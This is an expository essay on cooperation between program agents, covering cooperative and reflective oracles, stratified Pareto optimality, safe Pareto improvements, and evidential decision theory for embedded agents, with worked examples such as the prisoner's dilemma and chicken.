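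In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Armstrong argued for the equivalent of no penalty. He would give each player what the other considers that player's fair share. In the four-round dilemma above, the first agent would get 11 and the second 12, which is better for both than Yudkowsky's 10 and 11. A commenter objected that a player then has no reason to treat the other well. In the table's first row, an opponent of the greedy player can get 0.8 by cooperating fully or by defecting, but the greedy player gets 1.1 if the opponent cooperates and −0.4 if it defects. An opponent with even a slight preference for harming others would defect. A small penalty removes this problem and only slightly lowers the payoffs when two greedy players meet.

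The last column also shows a flaw in this fair set. With k = 0.1, a greedy player will cooperate with a constant defector with probability up to 23/70, for a payoff of about −0.33, when it could have got 0 by defecting. The defector has no reason to defect, because it gains less than the 0.8 it could have had by cooperating. But Yudkowsky's essay adds that when bargaining fails, an agent should do worse than the Nash equilibrium only if its opponent does too. The player can meet this condition by also requiring p ≤ 2q, which keeps its own payoff from falling below 0. Two greedy players still reach the same result, because 23/30 satisfies the new requirement.

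### Chicken

In the dilemma, the players agree that more joint cooperation is better. In chicken, they also have to settle who gives way. Each driver swerves or goes straight, with these payoffs:

| First driver | Second driver | U1 | U2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| swerves | swerves | 2 | 2 |
| straight | swerves | 3 | 2 |
| swerves | straight | 2 | 3 |
| straight | straight | 0 | 0 |

Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second drivers swerve. Swerving always gives the first driver 2, while going straight gives 3b on average. In the mixed Nash equilibrium these payoffs are equal, so b = 2/3. Likewise, a = 2/3, and each driver gets 2 on average.

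If both instead swerve with the same probability s, each gets

2s² + 3s(1 − s) + 2s(1 − s) = 5s − 3s²

Each driver's expected payoff is highest at s = 5/6, where it is 25/12, or about 2.08. The drivers then crash one time in 36, compared with one in nine in the mixed equilibrium.

A driver can aim for this outcome by swerving as often as the other does, up to a probability of 5/6. If the other swerves more often than that, the driver goes straight. When the other's swerving probability b is exactly 5/6, the driver's fair responses include every swerving probability a from 0 to 5/6, which makes the rule a Kakutani map. For two such drivers, the consistent predictions are those with a = b ≤ 5/6. Both drivers' payoffs rise with this shared probability, so the oracle selects a = b = 5/6.

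Best responders can't stay there, because when the other driver swerves with probability 5/6, going straight gives an expected payoff of 2.5. If only the second driver is a best responder, there are three consistent predictions, and the second driver gets 2 in all of them. The first driver gets its highest payoff of the three, 3, when it goes straight and the second swerves, so the oracle selects that outcome.

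Against a driver who always goes straight, the matching driver goes straight too, and both get 0. Swerving would have given the matching driver 2. Crashing is worthwhile only if the threat of it discourages opponents from choosing programs that always go straight.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) look for a way to limit such losses without shared predictions. Their players are in a program game but may be wrong about which programs the others will submit. In one example, two assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. The first principal gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, the second gets 1 and 3, and both get 1 from slot 3. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. If each assistant expects the other to give in, both will insist on their own principal's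 favourite slot and both principals will get 0.

One proposal is to use programs that renegotiate. Each program has a default, which is what it would do without renegotiating. If the two defaults lead to an inefficient outcome and both programs specify the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep to their defaults. In the example, two stubborn assistants could agree in advance to replace a clash with slot 3, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0.

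DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player does at least as well in expectation by using a program that secures the lowest payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome. The proof relies on certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, including that nobody punishes a willingness to renegotiate. The secured payoff is 1 each in the scheduling example and 2 each in the chicken game above, where two drivers who would crash by default could both swerve instead. The guarantee can't be raised in general, because the players may still disagree about any further improvement. An oracle that selects a Pareto optimal prediction can do better, but only for players who all rely on it.

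### Selection can't add predictions

The players' rules determine which predictions are consistent, and the oracle can choose only among those. A best responder in the prisoner's dilemma has the rule f(p, q) = 0, so for two best responders, mutual defection is the only outcome in F and is therefore Pareto optimal in F. The following table shows the effect of selection for several pairs of rules.

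| First player | Second player | Consistent predictions | Selected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| best response | best response | p = q = 0 | mutual defection |
| matches | best response | p = q = 0 | mutual defection |
| matches | cooperates slightly less than the first | p = q = 0 | mutual defection |
| matches | matches | every p = q | full cooperation |
| NicerBot | NicerBot | p = q = 1 | full cooperation |

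In the third row, one player cooperates with probability p − ε, or 0 if that is negative. However small ε is, the matching agent has to lower its own probability to match, and the other player then goes lower still, so no prediction above 0 is consistent. The greedy players in the second example avoid this because they stop seeking an advantage once the probability of cooperation falls to 23/30.

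Selection can help best responders in games with several Nash equilibria. In HiLo, it gives them 2 each by selecting the equilibrium in which both choose high. In the stag hunt, it selects (Stag, Stag), which gives them 4 each, although Armstrong's LP could remain at (Hare, Hare). In chicken, it rules out the mixed equilibrium, because having one driver go straight while the other swerves is better for one and no worse for the other. It doesn't determine which driver goes straight.

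A complete account of cooperation between such agents needs a rule for each agent and a method of choosing between the predictions that their rules allow. *Cooperative Oracles* supplies much of the method but leaves each agent to choose its own rule. This turns the shared problem of dividing the gains from cooperation into a separate one for each agent, which only has to decide what it will accept, but the procedure doesn't help with that decision.

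The fair sets p ≤ q and q ≤ p depend on how we measure the payoffs, so they aren't a neutral starting point. Doubling all of the second player's payoffs changes none of its preferences. But if both players still refuse to get less than the other on the new scale, their conditions become p ≤ 0.8q and p ≥ 0.8q. The unique Pareto optimum is then q = 1 and p = 0.8, which gives the first player 1.2 and the second 0.6 on the original scale. Yudkowsky acknowledges the same difficulty in his essay, where he assumes a "magical" solution that identifies the fair outcome and asks how agents should act once they have one.

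## Whose interests the oracle counts, and when a cooperative oracle exists

Selecting a Pareto optimal prediction means counting every player's payoff, including those of players who can't affect the result. To see the problem, add a jailer to the prisoner's dilemma. He has no move, but he wants both prisoners to defect. His payoff is

U3 = −U1 − U2 = −(p + q)

The jailer has no strategy that lets him refuse an outcome, so his fair set contains every outcome. Suppose each prisoner refuses to get less than the other. As before, the consistent predictions are those in which both cooperate with the same probability t. Each prisoner then gets t, and the jailer gets −2t. Raising t helps the prisoners and hurts the jailer, so every value of t is Pareto optimal. The selection procedure may therefore settle on mutual defection.

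Leaving out spectators would solve this if the oracle served only one game, but a reflective oracle answers questions about all programs. Garrabrant's group treats every program as a player with a utility function, perhaps written in a comment in its source code. *Cooperative Oracles* points out that for every program with a utility function, there is another with the negative of that function. If one accurate oracle is better than another for some program, it is worse for that program's opposite. No accurate oracle is therefore a Pareto improvement on any other, so all of them are Pareto optimal, and requiring Pareto optimality doesn't narrow the choice.

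### Players who depend on one another

*Cooperative Oracles* decides whose interests count by looking at which players depend on which others. The jailer, for example, depends on the prisoners, but they don't depend on him. Each player has a list of the players it depends on, and only their actions can affect its payoff or whether it regards an outcome as fair. Dependence passes along chains, so if Ann depends on Bob and Bob depends on Carol, Ann depends on Carol. Every player counts as depending on itself.

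A change from one outcome to another is a stratified Pareto improvement for a player if it meets three conditions:

- the player gets a higher payoff;
- nobody the player depends on gets a lower payoff;
- everyone who doesn't depend on the player keeps the same strategy.

An outcome is stratified Pareto optimal if no player has a stratified Pareto improvement available among the outcomes that all players regard as fair.

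Suppose the prisoners both cooperate with probability 0.4, and compare this with full cooperation. Under full cooperation the first prisoner gains, and so does the second, on whom the first depends. The second prisoner and the jailer both depend on the first, so the conditions allow the change to affect them. The jailer loses, but no condition forbids that. The change is therefore a stratified improvement for the first prisoner, and the same argument rules out every t below 1.

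Moving the prisoners back towards defection doesn't count as a stratified improvement for the jailer. The prisoners don't depend on him, so a stratified improvement for him would have to leave their strategies unchanged, and his payoff would then stay the same. Full cooperation is therefore the only stratified Pareto optimum.

The condition about unchanged strategies matters because all games share one oracle. Switching to an oracle that gives two players a better result in a stag hunt might also change the result of an unrelated game of chicken. Without the condition, the switch could count as an improvement for the stag hunt players even if it made the drivers in the game of chicken crash.

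### Is this just ordinary Pareto improvement?

Alex Appel, writing as Diffractor, continued the work in 2018. A commenter objected that any stratified improvement must also be an ordinary Pareto improvement. Under the definition, some players cannot lose and nothing can change for the others, so it seems that nobody can lose. Fewer changes would then count as improvements than under the ordinary definition, whereas solving the jailer problem requires more to count.

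The objection fails because one kind of player is exempt from both requirements. The table shows what a stratified improvement for the first prisoner requires of everyone else.

| Other player | Depends on the first prisoner? | Does the first prisoner depend on it? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second prisoner | yes | yes | must not lose |
| Judge who sets the sentences | no | yes | keeps the same strategy |
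| Jailer | yes | no | none |
| Driver in another town | no | no | keeps the same strategy |

Players like the jailer, who depend on the first prisoner although the first prisoner doesn't depend on them, can lose any amount. The commenter later withdrew the objection. It would have been correct if the definition had required everyone the player *doesn't depend on* to stay unaffected, since that would have included the jailer.

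The commenter was right that the definition is stricter in one respect. Suppose two friends would be equally happy to spend the evening together at the cinema or at home, and a neighbour wants quiet. Moving the friends from home to the cinema is an ordinary Pareto improvement, because the neighbour gains and nobody loses. But it isn't a stratified improvement for either friend, because neither gains. It isn't one for the neighbour either, because the friends don't depend on the neighbour and so must keep their plans. Both outcomes are therefore stratified Pareto optimal, and a spectator's preferences can't break a tie between outcomes that the participants like equally.

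### Why a finite game has a stratified optimum

The existence proof for finitely many players puts two players in the same group if each depends on the other. At least one group must depend on nobody outside it, because otherwise we could keep moving from each group to a new one it depends on, and with finitely many players we would eventually run out of groups.

We start with a group that depends on nobody else. Its members' payoffs and fair sets involve only one another, so by the argument in the previous section, it has a Pareto optimal outcome among those its members regard as fair. We choose one such outcome and fix the members' strategies. The remaining players can treat these strategies as constants, so at least one remaining group depends on nobody outside it whose strategy is still open. We choose a Pareto optimal outcome for that group in the same way and continue until everyone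 has a strategy.

With the two prisoners and the jailer, this method first fixes full cooperation between the prisoners. The jailer comes next, but he has nothing to choose. If he had a move, such as preparing the prisoners' release papers, he would choose it with their cooperation already fixed.

To check that the result is stratified Pareto optimal, suppose some player had a stratified improvement. Everyone the player depends on is either in its own group or in an earlier one. Players in earlier groups don't depend on this player, so the improvement must leave their strategies unchanged. Within the player's own group, the player gains and nobody loses, which would be an ordinary Pareto improvement for that group with the earlier strategies fixed. But the method chose an outcome for which no such improvement exists.

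### A row of players with no beginning

There are infinitely many programs, and with infinitely many players there may be no group to start from. *Cooperative Oracles* gives an example with one player for every integer, positive and negative. Player i outputs 1 with probability r(i), and its payoff is also r(i), so it wants to output 1 as often as possible. Its fair set depends on the player before it:

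- if r(i − 1) is above 0, then r(i) must be half of r(i − 1);
- if r(i − 1) is 0, then r(i) can be anything from 0 to 1.

This is a valid fair set. As r(i − 1) falls towards 0, the required response also falls towards 0, which is one of the responses allowed when r(i − 1) = 0. The graph is therefore closed, even though the set of allowed responses suddenly expands at that point.

In an outcome that everyone regards as fair, if player 10 has probability 0.1, player 9 must have either 0 or 0.2. If player 9 has 0.2, player 8 must have 0 or 0.4, and so on. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the doubling must stop at some first player with a probability above 0. Everyone before that player has probability 0, and everyone after has half the probability of the previous player. The only other possibility is that all the players have probability 0.

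None of these outcomes is stratified Pareto optimal. Suppose player 10 is the first above 0 and has probability 1, so players 11 and 12 have 1/2 and 1/4. Player 9 can do better by moving from 0 to 1. This halves the probability of every later player, but player 9 doesn't depend on them, so their losses don't count. Player 8 can then do the same, then player 7, and so on without end. If everyone has probability 0, any player can start the process.

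A row with a first player doesn't have this problem, because no earlier player can displace the first. If the first player is free to choose, it takes probability 1 and the others follow with 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

### Allowing outcomes that are almost optimal

*Cooperative Oracles* fixes this problem by accepting limits of optimal outcomes. An outcome is an almost stratified Pareto optimum for a player if we can approach it, player by player, through outcomes that are stratified Pareto optimal for that player.

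An outcome is optimal for player 10 if player 9 is the first player with a probability above 0 and that probability is 1. Player 10's probability is then 1/2, which is its only fair response while player 9's strategy is fixed. The outcome is also optimal for player 10 if the first player above 0 is player 8, which leaves player 10 with a probability of 1/4, or player 7, which leaves it with 1/8. As the first player above 0 moves further back, each player's probability approaches 0. The outcome in which everyone has probability 0 is therefore almost optimal for player 10 and, by the same argument, for everyone else.

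In this game it is the only outcome that is almost optimal for every player. In any other fair outcome, some player has probability 0 while the next player has a positive probability. Any outcome that is optimal for the player with probability 0 would give that player a positive probability and the next player half as much. If that player's probability approaches 0, the next player's must too, so these optimal outcomes can't approach the fair outcome, where the next player's probability is positive.

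The repaired definition therefore selects the outcome that gives every player its lowest possible payoff. Garrabrant concedes that this outcome has many Pareto improvements but argues that it is the best one could hope for. The players have only roughly continuous access to what the others do, so he thinks an outcome should fail the test only if someone can point out an improvement continuously. Some outcomes arbitrarily close to the all-zeros outcome have tiny positive probabilities and can't be improved for a given player. This defence explains why the definition fits the mathematics of fixed points, but it gives the players little reason to be satisfied with the result.

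An almost stratified optimum always exists, even with infinitely many players. For any finite set of players, the earlier argument gives an outcome that is stratified Pareto optimal for everyone in the set, so the outcomes that are almost optimal for all of them form a non-empty compact set. Considering finitely many more players can shrink this set but never empty it, so by compactness at least one outcome belongs to all these sets.

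A commenter on Appel's work wondered how taking limits could help, since an empty set has no limits to add. Appel replied that an outcome is optimal *for a particular player*. In the endless row, each player has outcomes that are optimal for it, but no outcome is optimal for all players. If we looked for a common outcome first, we would have nothing to take limits of. If we take limits for each player first and then look for a common outcome, we get the outcome with all zeros.

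### From outcomes to oracles

The procedure described so far only chooses outcomes, but a cooperative oracle must also be right about every program that uses it. The fourth essay in the series was supposed to define such an oracle and prove that one exists, but Garrabrant stopped because a co-author was trying to write the work up as a formal paper. In the comments on *Cooperative Oracles*, he answered a question about the paper by linking to Appel's 2018 account, which states the theorems and sketches one proof but omits the full proofs because of their length.

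Appel represents a player as two oracle machines, one that produces the player's strategy and one that represents its utility function. With any oracle, the second machine must halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1, and the player's utility is the probability that it outputs 1. A player depends directly on itself and on every player that either of its machines may ask the oracle about. The three conditions for a stratified improvement now compare two reflective oracles instead of two outcomes.

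In the weak form of Theorem 1, Appel states that there is a reflective oracle that is almost stratified Pareto optimal for all players. Appel calls such an oracle a weak cooperative oracle.

The full theorem gives a stronger guarantee for players whose dependencies eventually end. Appel calls a finite group of players well-founded if they query the oracle only about one another or about players in other well-founded groups. The definition builds up from finite groups that depend on nobody else. The two prisoners form one well-founded group, and the jailer, who depends on them, forms another. No player in the endless row belongs to a well-founded group.

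The full form of Theorem 1 states that a strong cooperative oracle exists, meaning a reflective oracle that is almost stratified Pareto optimal for all players and stratified Pareto optimal for every player in a well-founded group. Most games that interest game theorists have finitely many players who depend only on one another, so the full guarantee of stratified Pareto optimality applies to them.

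The proof sketch follows the earlier one but narrows a set of oracles instead of fixing strategies. It starts with a finite set of players and keeps only the oracles that are Pareto optimal for a group that depends on nobody else. From these, it keeps those that are optimal for the next group, and so on. Taking limits and using compactness extends the result to all players.

Theorem 1 leaves a gap between oracles and games. It guarantees an oracle that no other oracle improves on, but the players' rules might allow a better outcome that no reflective oracle produces. In that case the best oracle would still leave the players short of what their rules allow. Theorem 2 closes the gap for a game with finitely many players, provided that:

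- each player has finitely many possible outputs;
- the players can query the oracle about one another but about no other players;
- each player halts with probability 1, given this access to the others;
- each player's strategy varies continuously with everyone's probabilities of producing each output.

Under these conditions, every point in the equilibrium set has a reflective oracle that makes the players play it. By Corollary 2, every Pareto optimal point in the set also has a strong cooperative oracle that does so.

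Two agents in the prisoner's dilemma that each match the other's probability of cooperating meet all the conditions. Each has two possible outputs, queries the oracle only about the other agent, and halts with probability 1. Each agent's probability of cooperating equals the other's, so it is a continuous function of the other's. If p and q are these probabilities, the equilibrium set contains every pair with p = q, and by Corollary 2 some strong cooperative oracle makes both agents cooperate with probability 1.

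The corollary doesn't determine which Pareto optimal point the players reach when there are several. In Appel's example, one player prefers going out to a film and the other prefers staying at home with a board game, but both would rather be together. Each goes wherever the other is more likely to go, and their behaviour changes rapidly but continuously as that likelihood crosses 50 per cent. There are three consistent predictions: both go out, both stay at home, or both randomise. A cooperative oracle rules out the third, but whether they go out or stay at home depends on which cooperative oracle they share. The theorems prove that such oracles exist but don't provide a way to find one, although *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for choosing an approximately Pareto optimal outcome in a finite game.

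### A jailer with a tiny amount of power

Dependence has no degrees, so a player with negligible influence counts as much as one with a great deal. A commenter on *Cooperative Oracles* showed this by changing the jailer example so that the jailer must give an extra 10^−10 units of utility to one prisoner of his choice. The prisoners' payoffs then depend on his choice, so all three players belong to the same group.

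The jailer's payoff is still the negative of the prisoners' combined payoff, so anything that benefits one member of the group hurts another. Every outcome in which the prisoners cooperate equally often, including mutual defection, is again stratified Pareto optimal. A ten-billionth of a unit is enough to bring back the original problem. Garrabrant agreed with the criticism and thought that better notions of dependence were the most interesting direction for further work, but said that the group had not found one.

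Another commenter suggested measuring how much one player's action can change another's payoff. The second prisoner can change the first prisoner's payoff by 2, while the jailer can change it by only 10^−10. This measure distinguishes the two, but the definition of an improvement would still have to take it into account. A simple cut-off would fully count a jailer just above it and ignore one just below it.

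Another suggestion was to reject any outcome that some coalition of players could improve on for all its members, whatever the other players did. This works well against the jailer. By cooperating fully, the prisoners can guarantee themselves at least 1 each, so they can reject mutual defection whatever the jailer does with his 10^−10. A prisoner acting alone can't reject full cooperation, because the other prisoner's choice might give him 0, so defecting guarantees him at most the tiny bonus.

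A reply identified this idea as close to the core, a standard concept in coalition theory. But the core can be empty. If three people divide a dollar by majority vote, every division leaves some pair with at most two thirds between them, and that pair could take the whole dollar and split it so that both do better. A selection rule based on coalitions would need another way to choose in such games, whereas a Pareto optimum exists whenever the set of fair outcomes is compact and non-empty.

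### Dependence that comes from the source code

*Cooperative Oracles* calls its test for dependence a "clunky syntactic notion". One program depends on another if it queries the oracle about that program, even if the answer makes no difference. If the first prisoner's code queries the oracle about the powerless jailer and discards the answer, the prisoner still depends on the jailer. Since the jailer also depends on the prisoner, they are now in the same group, and mutual defection may be stratified Pareto optimal again.

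A commenter on Appel's work noted that a player can bring any utility function into the calculation by asking the oracle about a made-up player who has that utility function and a trivial strategy. Apart from breaking ties, adding a utility function can only make more outcomes Pareto optimal, so this works better for obstructing the selection of a good outcome than for securing a particular one.

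Players can also remove dependencies without changing what they do. The same commenter pointed out that a program could run another player's code instead of asking the oracle about it, and leave any further queries to the oracle. The film and board game example shows why this might pay. Let output 1 mean going to the film, and give the players simple programs:

A = O(B, 1/2)

B = O(A, 1/2)

Suppose that A runs B's code instead of asking about B. This code makes a single query about A, so A's program becomes

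A = O(A, 1/2)

The same three outcomes are still consistent. But if A's utility function also runs B's code instead of querying the oracle about B, A depends only on itself, while B still depends on A. A change from the board game to the film is then a stratified improvement for A, even though B is worse off. The reverse change is not a stratified improvement for B, because A doesn't depend on B and must keep its strategy. So A gets the film by rewriting its code. If B does the same, the two programs run each other forever.

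Appel accepted that the trick works and took it as a reason not to query about more programs than necessary. The trick is less effective when three players all query the oracle about one another. The first player can run the second's code instead of querying about it, but that code queries about the third player, whose code queries about the second. The first player therefore still depends on the second through the third, and replacing all the queries this way would lead to an infinite regress.

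### Responses that the oracle can't mix

Theorem 2 requires continuous strategies, which excludes many simple programs. For example, it excludes the Matching Pennies programs and the best responders of Fallenstein and colleagues, because their behaviour jumps when the probability they query crosses 1/2. A player can avoid the jump by drawing the query's threshold at random between 0.49 and 0.51, which makes its probability of outputting 1 rise steeply but continuously.

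Best responders don't need Theorem 2 in the two-action games covered earlier, because every Nash equilibrium with rational payoffs already has a reflective oracle that produces it. Other discontinuous programs are harder. Kakutani's theorem allows a player a convex set of responses, but a program must have some way to produce each one.

Appel considered two ways it might do this. The program might never finish, which leaves the oracle free to assign it any probability. But it makes little sense to say that a player in Matching Pennies never chooses a side and yet shows heads half the time. Alternatively, the program might finish with a response that depends on how the oracle randomises at the threshold. Appel found in January 2018 that the possible responses may then not form a convex set.

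In the counterexample, player A tosses a fair coin. Player B has three moves and follows these steps:

- Query the oracle on (A, 1/2). If the answer is 0, play move 3.
- If the answer is 1, make the same query again. If the second answer is 1, play move 1, and if it is 0, play move 2.

A outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle may return 1 to this query with any probability. Let q now stand for that probability. The two answers are independent, so B plays move 1 with probability q², move 2 with probability q(1 − q), and move 3 with probability 1 − q.

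| Case | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| q = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of these two responses | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| q = √0.625 (about 0.79) | 62.5% | about 16.6% | about 20.9% |

B's possible responses form a curve that does not include the average in the third row, so they are not a convex set. To play move 1 with probability 62.5 per cent, B needs q = √0.625, but the other two probabilities then differ from those in the average, as the last row shows. No oracle can therefore make B play the average, even though B always finishes after at most two queries.

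B's responses form a curve because it asks the same question twice. If B asked once and reused the answer, it would play move 1 with probability q and move 3 with probability 1 − q, and these responses would form a convex set. A program with only two moves and a limit on its number of queries also avoids the problem, because its chance of playing the first move varies continuously with the oracle's probabilities at the thresholds and so takes every value between its lowest and its highest.

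The continuity condition, which Appel thought might be unnecessary, is still needed even when each player's responses are convex. Suppose A again tosses a fair coin, and two other players, B and C, each query the oracle on (A, 1/2) and output the answer. Considered separately, each can output 1 with any probability from 0 to 1, so the equilibrium set includes the outcome in which B always outputs 1 and C always outputs 0. But a reflective oracle returns 1 to a given query with the same probability whoever asks, so B and C must output 1 with the same probability. If they want their outputs to differ, no oracle can give them the best outcome in their equilibrium set. An oracle could do so if C asked about a copy of A with an extra comment in its code, because it could then answer C's query with a different probability.

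## The case for treating one's own choice as evidence about the other agent

An agent can also reach cooperation by changing how it compares its actions, without a special matching rule or a well-chosen oracle. The best responders of Fallenstein and colleagues evaluate both actions against the same prediction of the other player. An evidential agent instead estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate if the agent itself cooperates, and how likely if it defects. On this view, the best responders defect because they use a causal counterfactual, which holds the other player's behaviour fixed while one's own action changes, not because the players predict each other.

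### How strong the evidence has to be

Let qC be the probability that the second player cooperates given that the first does, and qD the probability that it cooperates given that the first defects. The first player's payoff is 2q − p, so it expects 2qC − 1 from cooperating and 2qD from defecting. Write Δ for the difference qC − qD. Cooperating is then better by

2qC − 1 − 2qD = 2Δ − 1

which is positive when Δ exceeds 1/2. Cooperating costs 1 and the other's cooperation is worth 2, so one's own cooperation has to make the other's more likely by over 50 percentage points.

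| qC | qD | Δ | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The top row describes two exact copies of a deterministic program. In the bottom row, the other player is very likely to cooperate, but its behaviour is independent of the first player's, so an evidential agent defects, as a causal agent would.

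Causal decision theorists answer with a dominance argument. Defecting gives the first player 2 instead of 1 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects. One of these cases must hold, and the first player cannot affect which. A friend who could see the other player's choice would recommend defecting in either case.

An evidential agent accepts both comparisons but denies that they settle the choice, because they leave out how likely each case is given each action. With an exact copy, the players can't move differently, so the agent is choosing between payoffs of 1 and 0. As for the friend, an evidential agent who knew the other's move would defect too, because its own action would no longer be evidence about that move. The causal theorist can still ask why the agent needs to hear the advice when it already knows what the advice would be.

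Evidential theorists also point out that evidential twins get 1 each, while causal twins get 0. Causal theorists reply that a causal twin never had the chance to get 1, because its opponent was going to defect anyway, and that it did as well as it could against a defector. The two sides can agree about every probability and payoff and still disagree about whether an action's value includes what it indicates or only what it causes.

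### What an agent can learn from its own act

Another objection is that evidential reasoning, even if we accept it, does not lead to cooperation, because an agent that already knows how it reasons learns nothing from seeing what it does.

Suppose two copies of a program randomize their choices independently. The first copy thinks the program's probability of cooperating is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If it cooperates, the higher figure becomes more likely, and the probability that the other copy cooperates, qC, is 0.82. If it defects, the corresponding probability, qD, is 0.18. The difference Δ is 0.64, so cooperating is better. Its choice is evidence about the other copy only because it is uncertain about their shared program. If it reads the code and finds that the figure is 0.9, it knows the other copy will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever it does itself. Δ then falls to 0,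 and it should defect. The same happens if the figure is 0.1.

This argument works well against programs that use private randomness, but it is less convincing against deterministic copies, because an agent can have its complete source code and still have to run it to find out what it will do. Someone who knows the rules of multiplication still learns something by working out 17 × 23, including that every other correct calculation will give 391. Likewise, when a deterministic agent reaches a conclusion, it learns what its copy will conclude.

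That reply doesn't help an agent that already knows its conclusion. If the agent is certain to cooperate, its probability of defecting is 0, so the probability that the other agent cooperates given that the first defects is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Evidential theory then needs a further account of what the agent should expect from an action it is sure not to take.

### Agents that predict themselves

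*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from a team mostly at Google, develops a theory of learning for agents of this kind. A Bayesian agent of the sort Kalai and Lehrer studied has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate from that environment. An embedded Bayesian agent instead has beliefs about whole universes, where each universe is a hypothesis that generates both the agent's actions and its observations.

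The agent updates these beliefs after each observation and each of its own actions. When it acts, it gives more weight to the universes in which that action was likely. If the other player cooperates in most of those universes, the agent also assigns a higher probability to the other player cooperating. To choose, the agent conditions on each available action and takes the one with the highest expected discounted reward. This is the framework's "embedded best response". A causal agent could start from the same beliefs but would update them only on observations.

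In the framework's model of repeated games, the players' simultaneous moves are independent given the history in each universe. Δ therefore comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which universe is real. The agent acts as if it were choosing its universe, although its universe already determines how it will choose.

The framework also avoids the 0/0 problem. The agent predicts its own next action, but an agent that plans in full ignores this prediction when it compares actions. Its beliefs must also give every possible history and action some positive probability, a condition called a "grain of uncertainty". Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition.

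*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives two reasons for using evidential rather than causal choice. Evidential choice gives agents new ways to reach cooperation, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions. Neither reason would persuade a causal theorist, because the first depends on cooperation in the twins' dilemma being a point in favour, which the causal theorist disputes, and the second is about convenience.

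### Why a simplicity prior favours similar agents

Agents often resemble each other for ordinary reasons. They may have a common origin, like several AI systems built on one base model, or they may have found the same solution to the same problem. The framework measures this functional similarity by comparing how probable a policy and an environment are together with how probable they would be if they were independent:

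log [ w(policy, environment) / (w(policy) × w(environment)) ]

Here w is the agent's prior, and the environment includes the other players.

For example, suppose the only policies are always cooperating and always defecting, and they are equally likely. The agent gives probability 1/4 to the other player being its copy and 3/4 to the other player being unrelated. The probability that both always cooperate is then 0.3125, compared with 0.25 for unrelated players, so the degree of similarity in that universe is log 1.25, or about 0.32 bits. But Δ is only 0.25, so the agent defects despite this similarity.

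A Solomonoff prior gives a hypothesis less weight the longer its shortest description. It therefore gives more weight to a universe with two identical agents than to one with two different agents, because one program and an instruction to use it twice take roughly half the length of two different programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a prior of this kind always links the agent's policy with its environment, whichever reference machine we use to measure length. It also suggests that this reasoning supports a strong prior belief that copies of the agent exist.

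The halved length doesn't establish that much. As a crude count, suppose that every agent's program is 100 bits long and the instruction to copy it takes 10 bits. Each universe with copies then has weight 2^−110, and each universe with two separately written programs has weight 2^−200. But there are 2^100 universes with copies and 2^200 with separately written programs, so the total weight is 2^−10 for copies and 1 for separately written programs. The agent would give copies a probability of about one in a thousand. A reference machine with a shorter copying instruction would give a higher probability, and simplicity doesn't determine which machine to use.

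If we draw universes from an agent's own prior, and the agent's beliefs allow for similarity, it predicts on average at least as well as it would if it ignored the link between policy and environment. A causal agent can use the same beliefs to predict equally well and still not treat its own choice as evidence.

### Two copies that have to find out

The framework's main example shows how much a small prior belief that the other agent is a copy can affect an agent's behavior. Two embedded agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with a discount factor of 0, so the history serves only as evidence. Every payoff is one unit higher than in the version used here, which doesn't affect the choice. Each agent assigns probability α to the other being an identical copy and 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same prior over policies.

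A copy makes the same move as the agent, but the agent's move is no evidence about what any other kind of player will do. Δ therefore equals the agent's current probability that the other player is a copy, and the agent cooperates once this probability exceeds 1/2.

The agents really are identical, so they make the same move in every round, and each match is further evidence. Let m_k be the probability that a policy drawn from the prior defects in all of the first k rounds against an opponent who does the same. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

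α / (α + (1 − α)m_k)

This rises as m_k falls, because unrelated players would need to produce the same unlikely run of defections twice, whereas copies need to produce it only once. Suppose that α = 0.2 and that a tenth of the prior's weight is on policies that defect forever. Of the remaining weight, half is on policies that cooperate in the first round, a quarter on policies that defect once and then cooperate, an eighth on policies that defect twice first, and so on.

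| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m_k | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both cooperate forever. If the only change is that three tenths of the weight is on policies that never stop defecting, then m_k stays above 0.3, the probability of a copy stays below 0.46, and both agents defect forever. In general, they end up cooperating if α is greater than m/(1 + m), where m is the limit of m_k.

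So cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, even between exact copies. The agents that defect forever learn to predict each other perfectly, but they never learn that they are copies, because a copy that always defects looks the same as a stranger that does.

### Beliefs about actions that nobody takes

Once two agents always cooperate, they get no evidence about the consequences of defecting, even though their reasons for cooperating depend on what those consequences would be.

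In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent plays an embedded best response to its beliefs, which correctly predict the actual course of play. Suppose that each player in a one-shot dilemma expects both to cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both to defect with probability ε. Each player is then certain that if it defects, the other defects too, however small ε is. The framework takes the limit as ε goes to 0 and keeps this conditional belief. Cooperating is therefore the best response, so both players cooperate, and nothing contradicts their beliefs.

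But suppose each player instead assigns the probability ε to the outcome in which it defects alone. In the limit it still predicts mutual cooperation, but it now expects to get 2 by defecting, so it defects. Which of these beliefs a player holds depends on its prior, because mutual cooperation fits both equally well.

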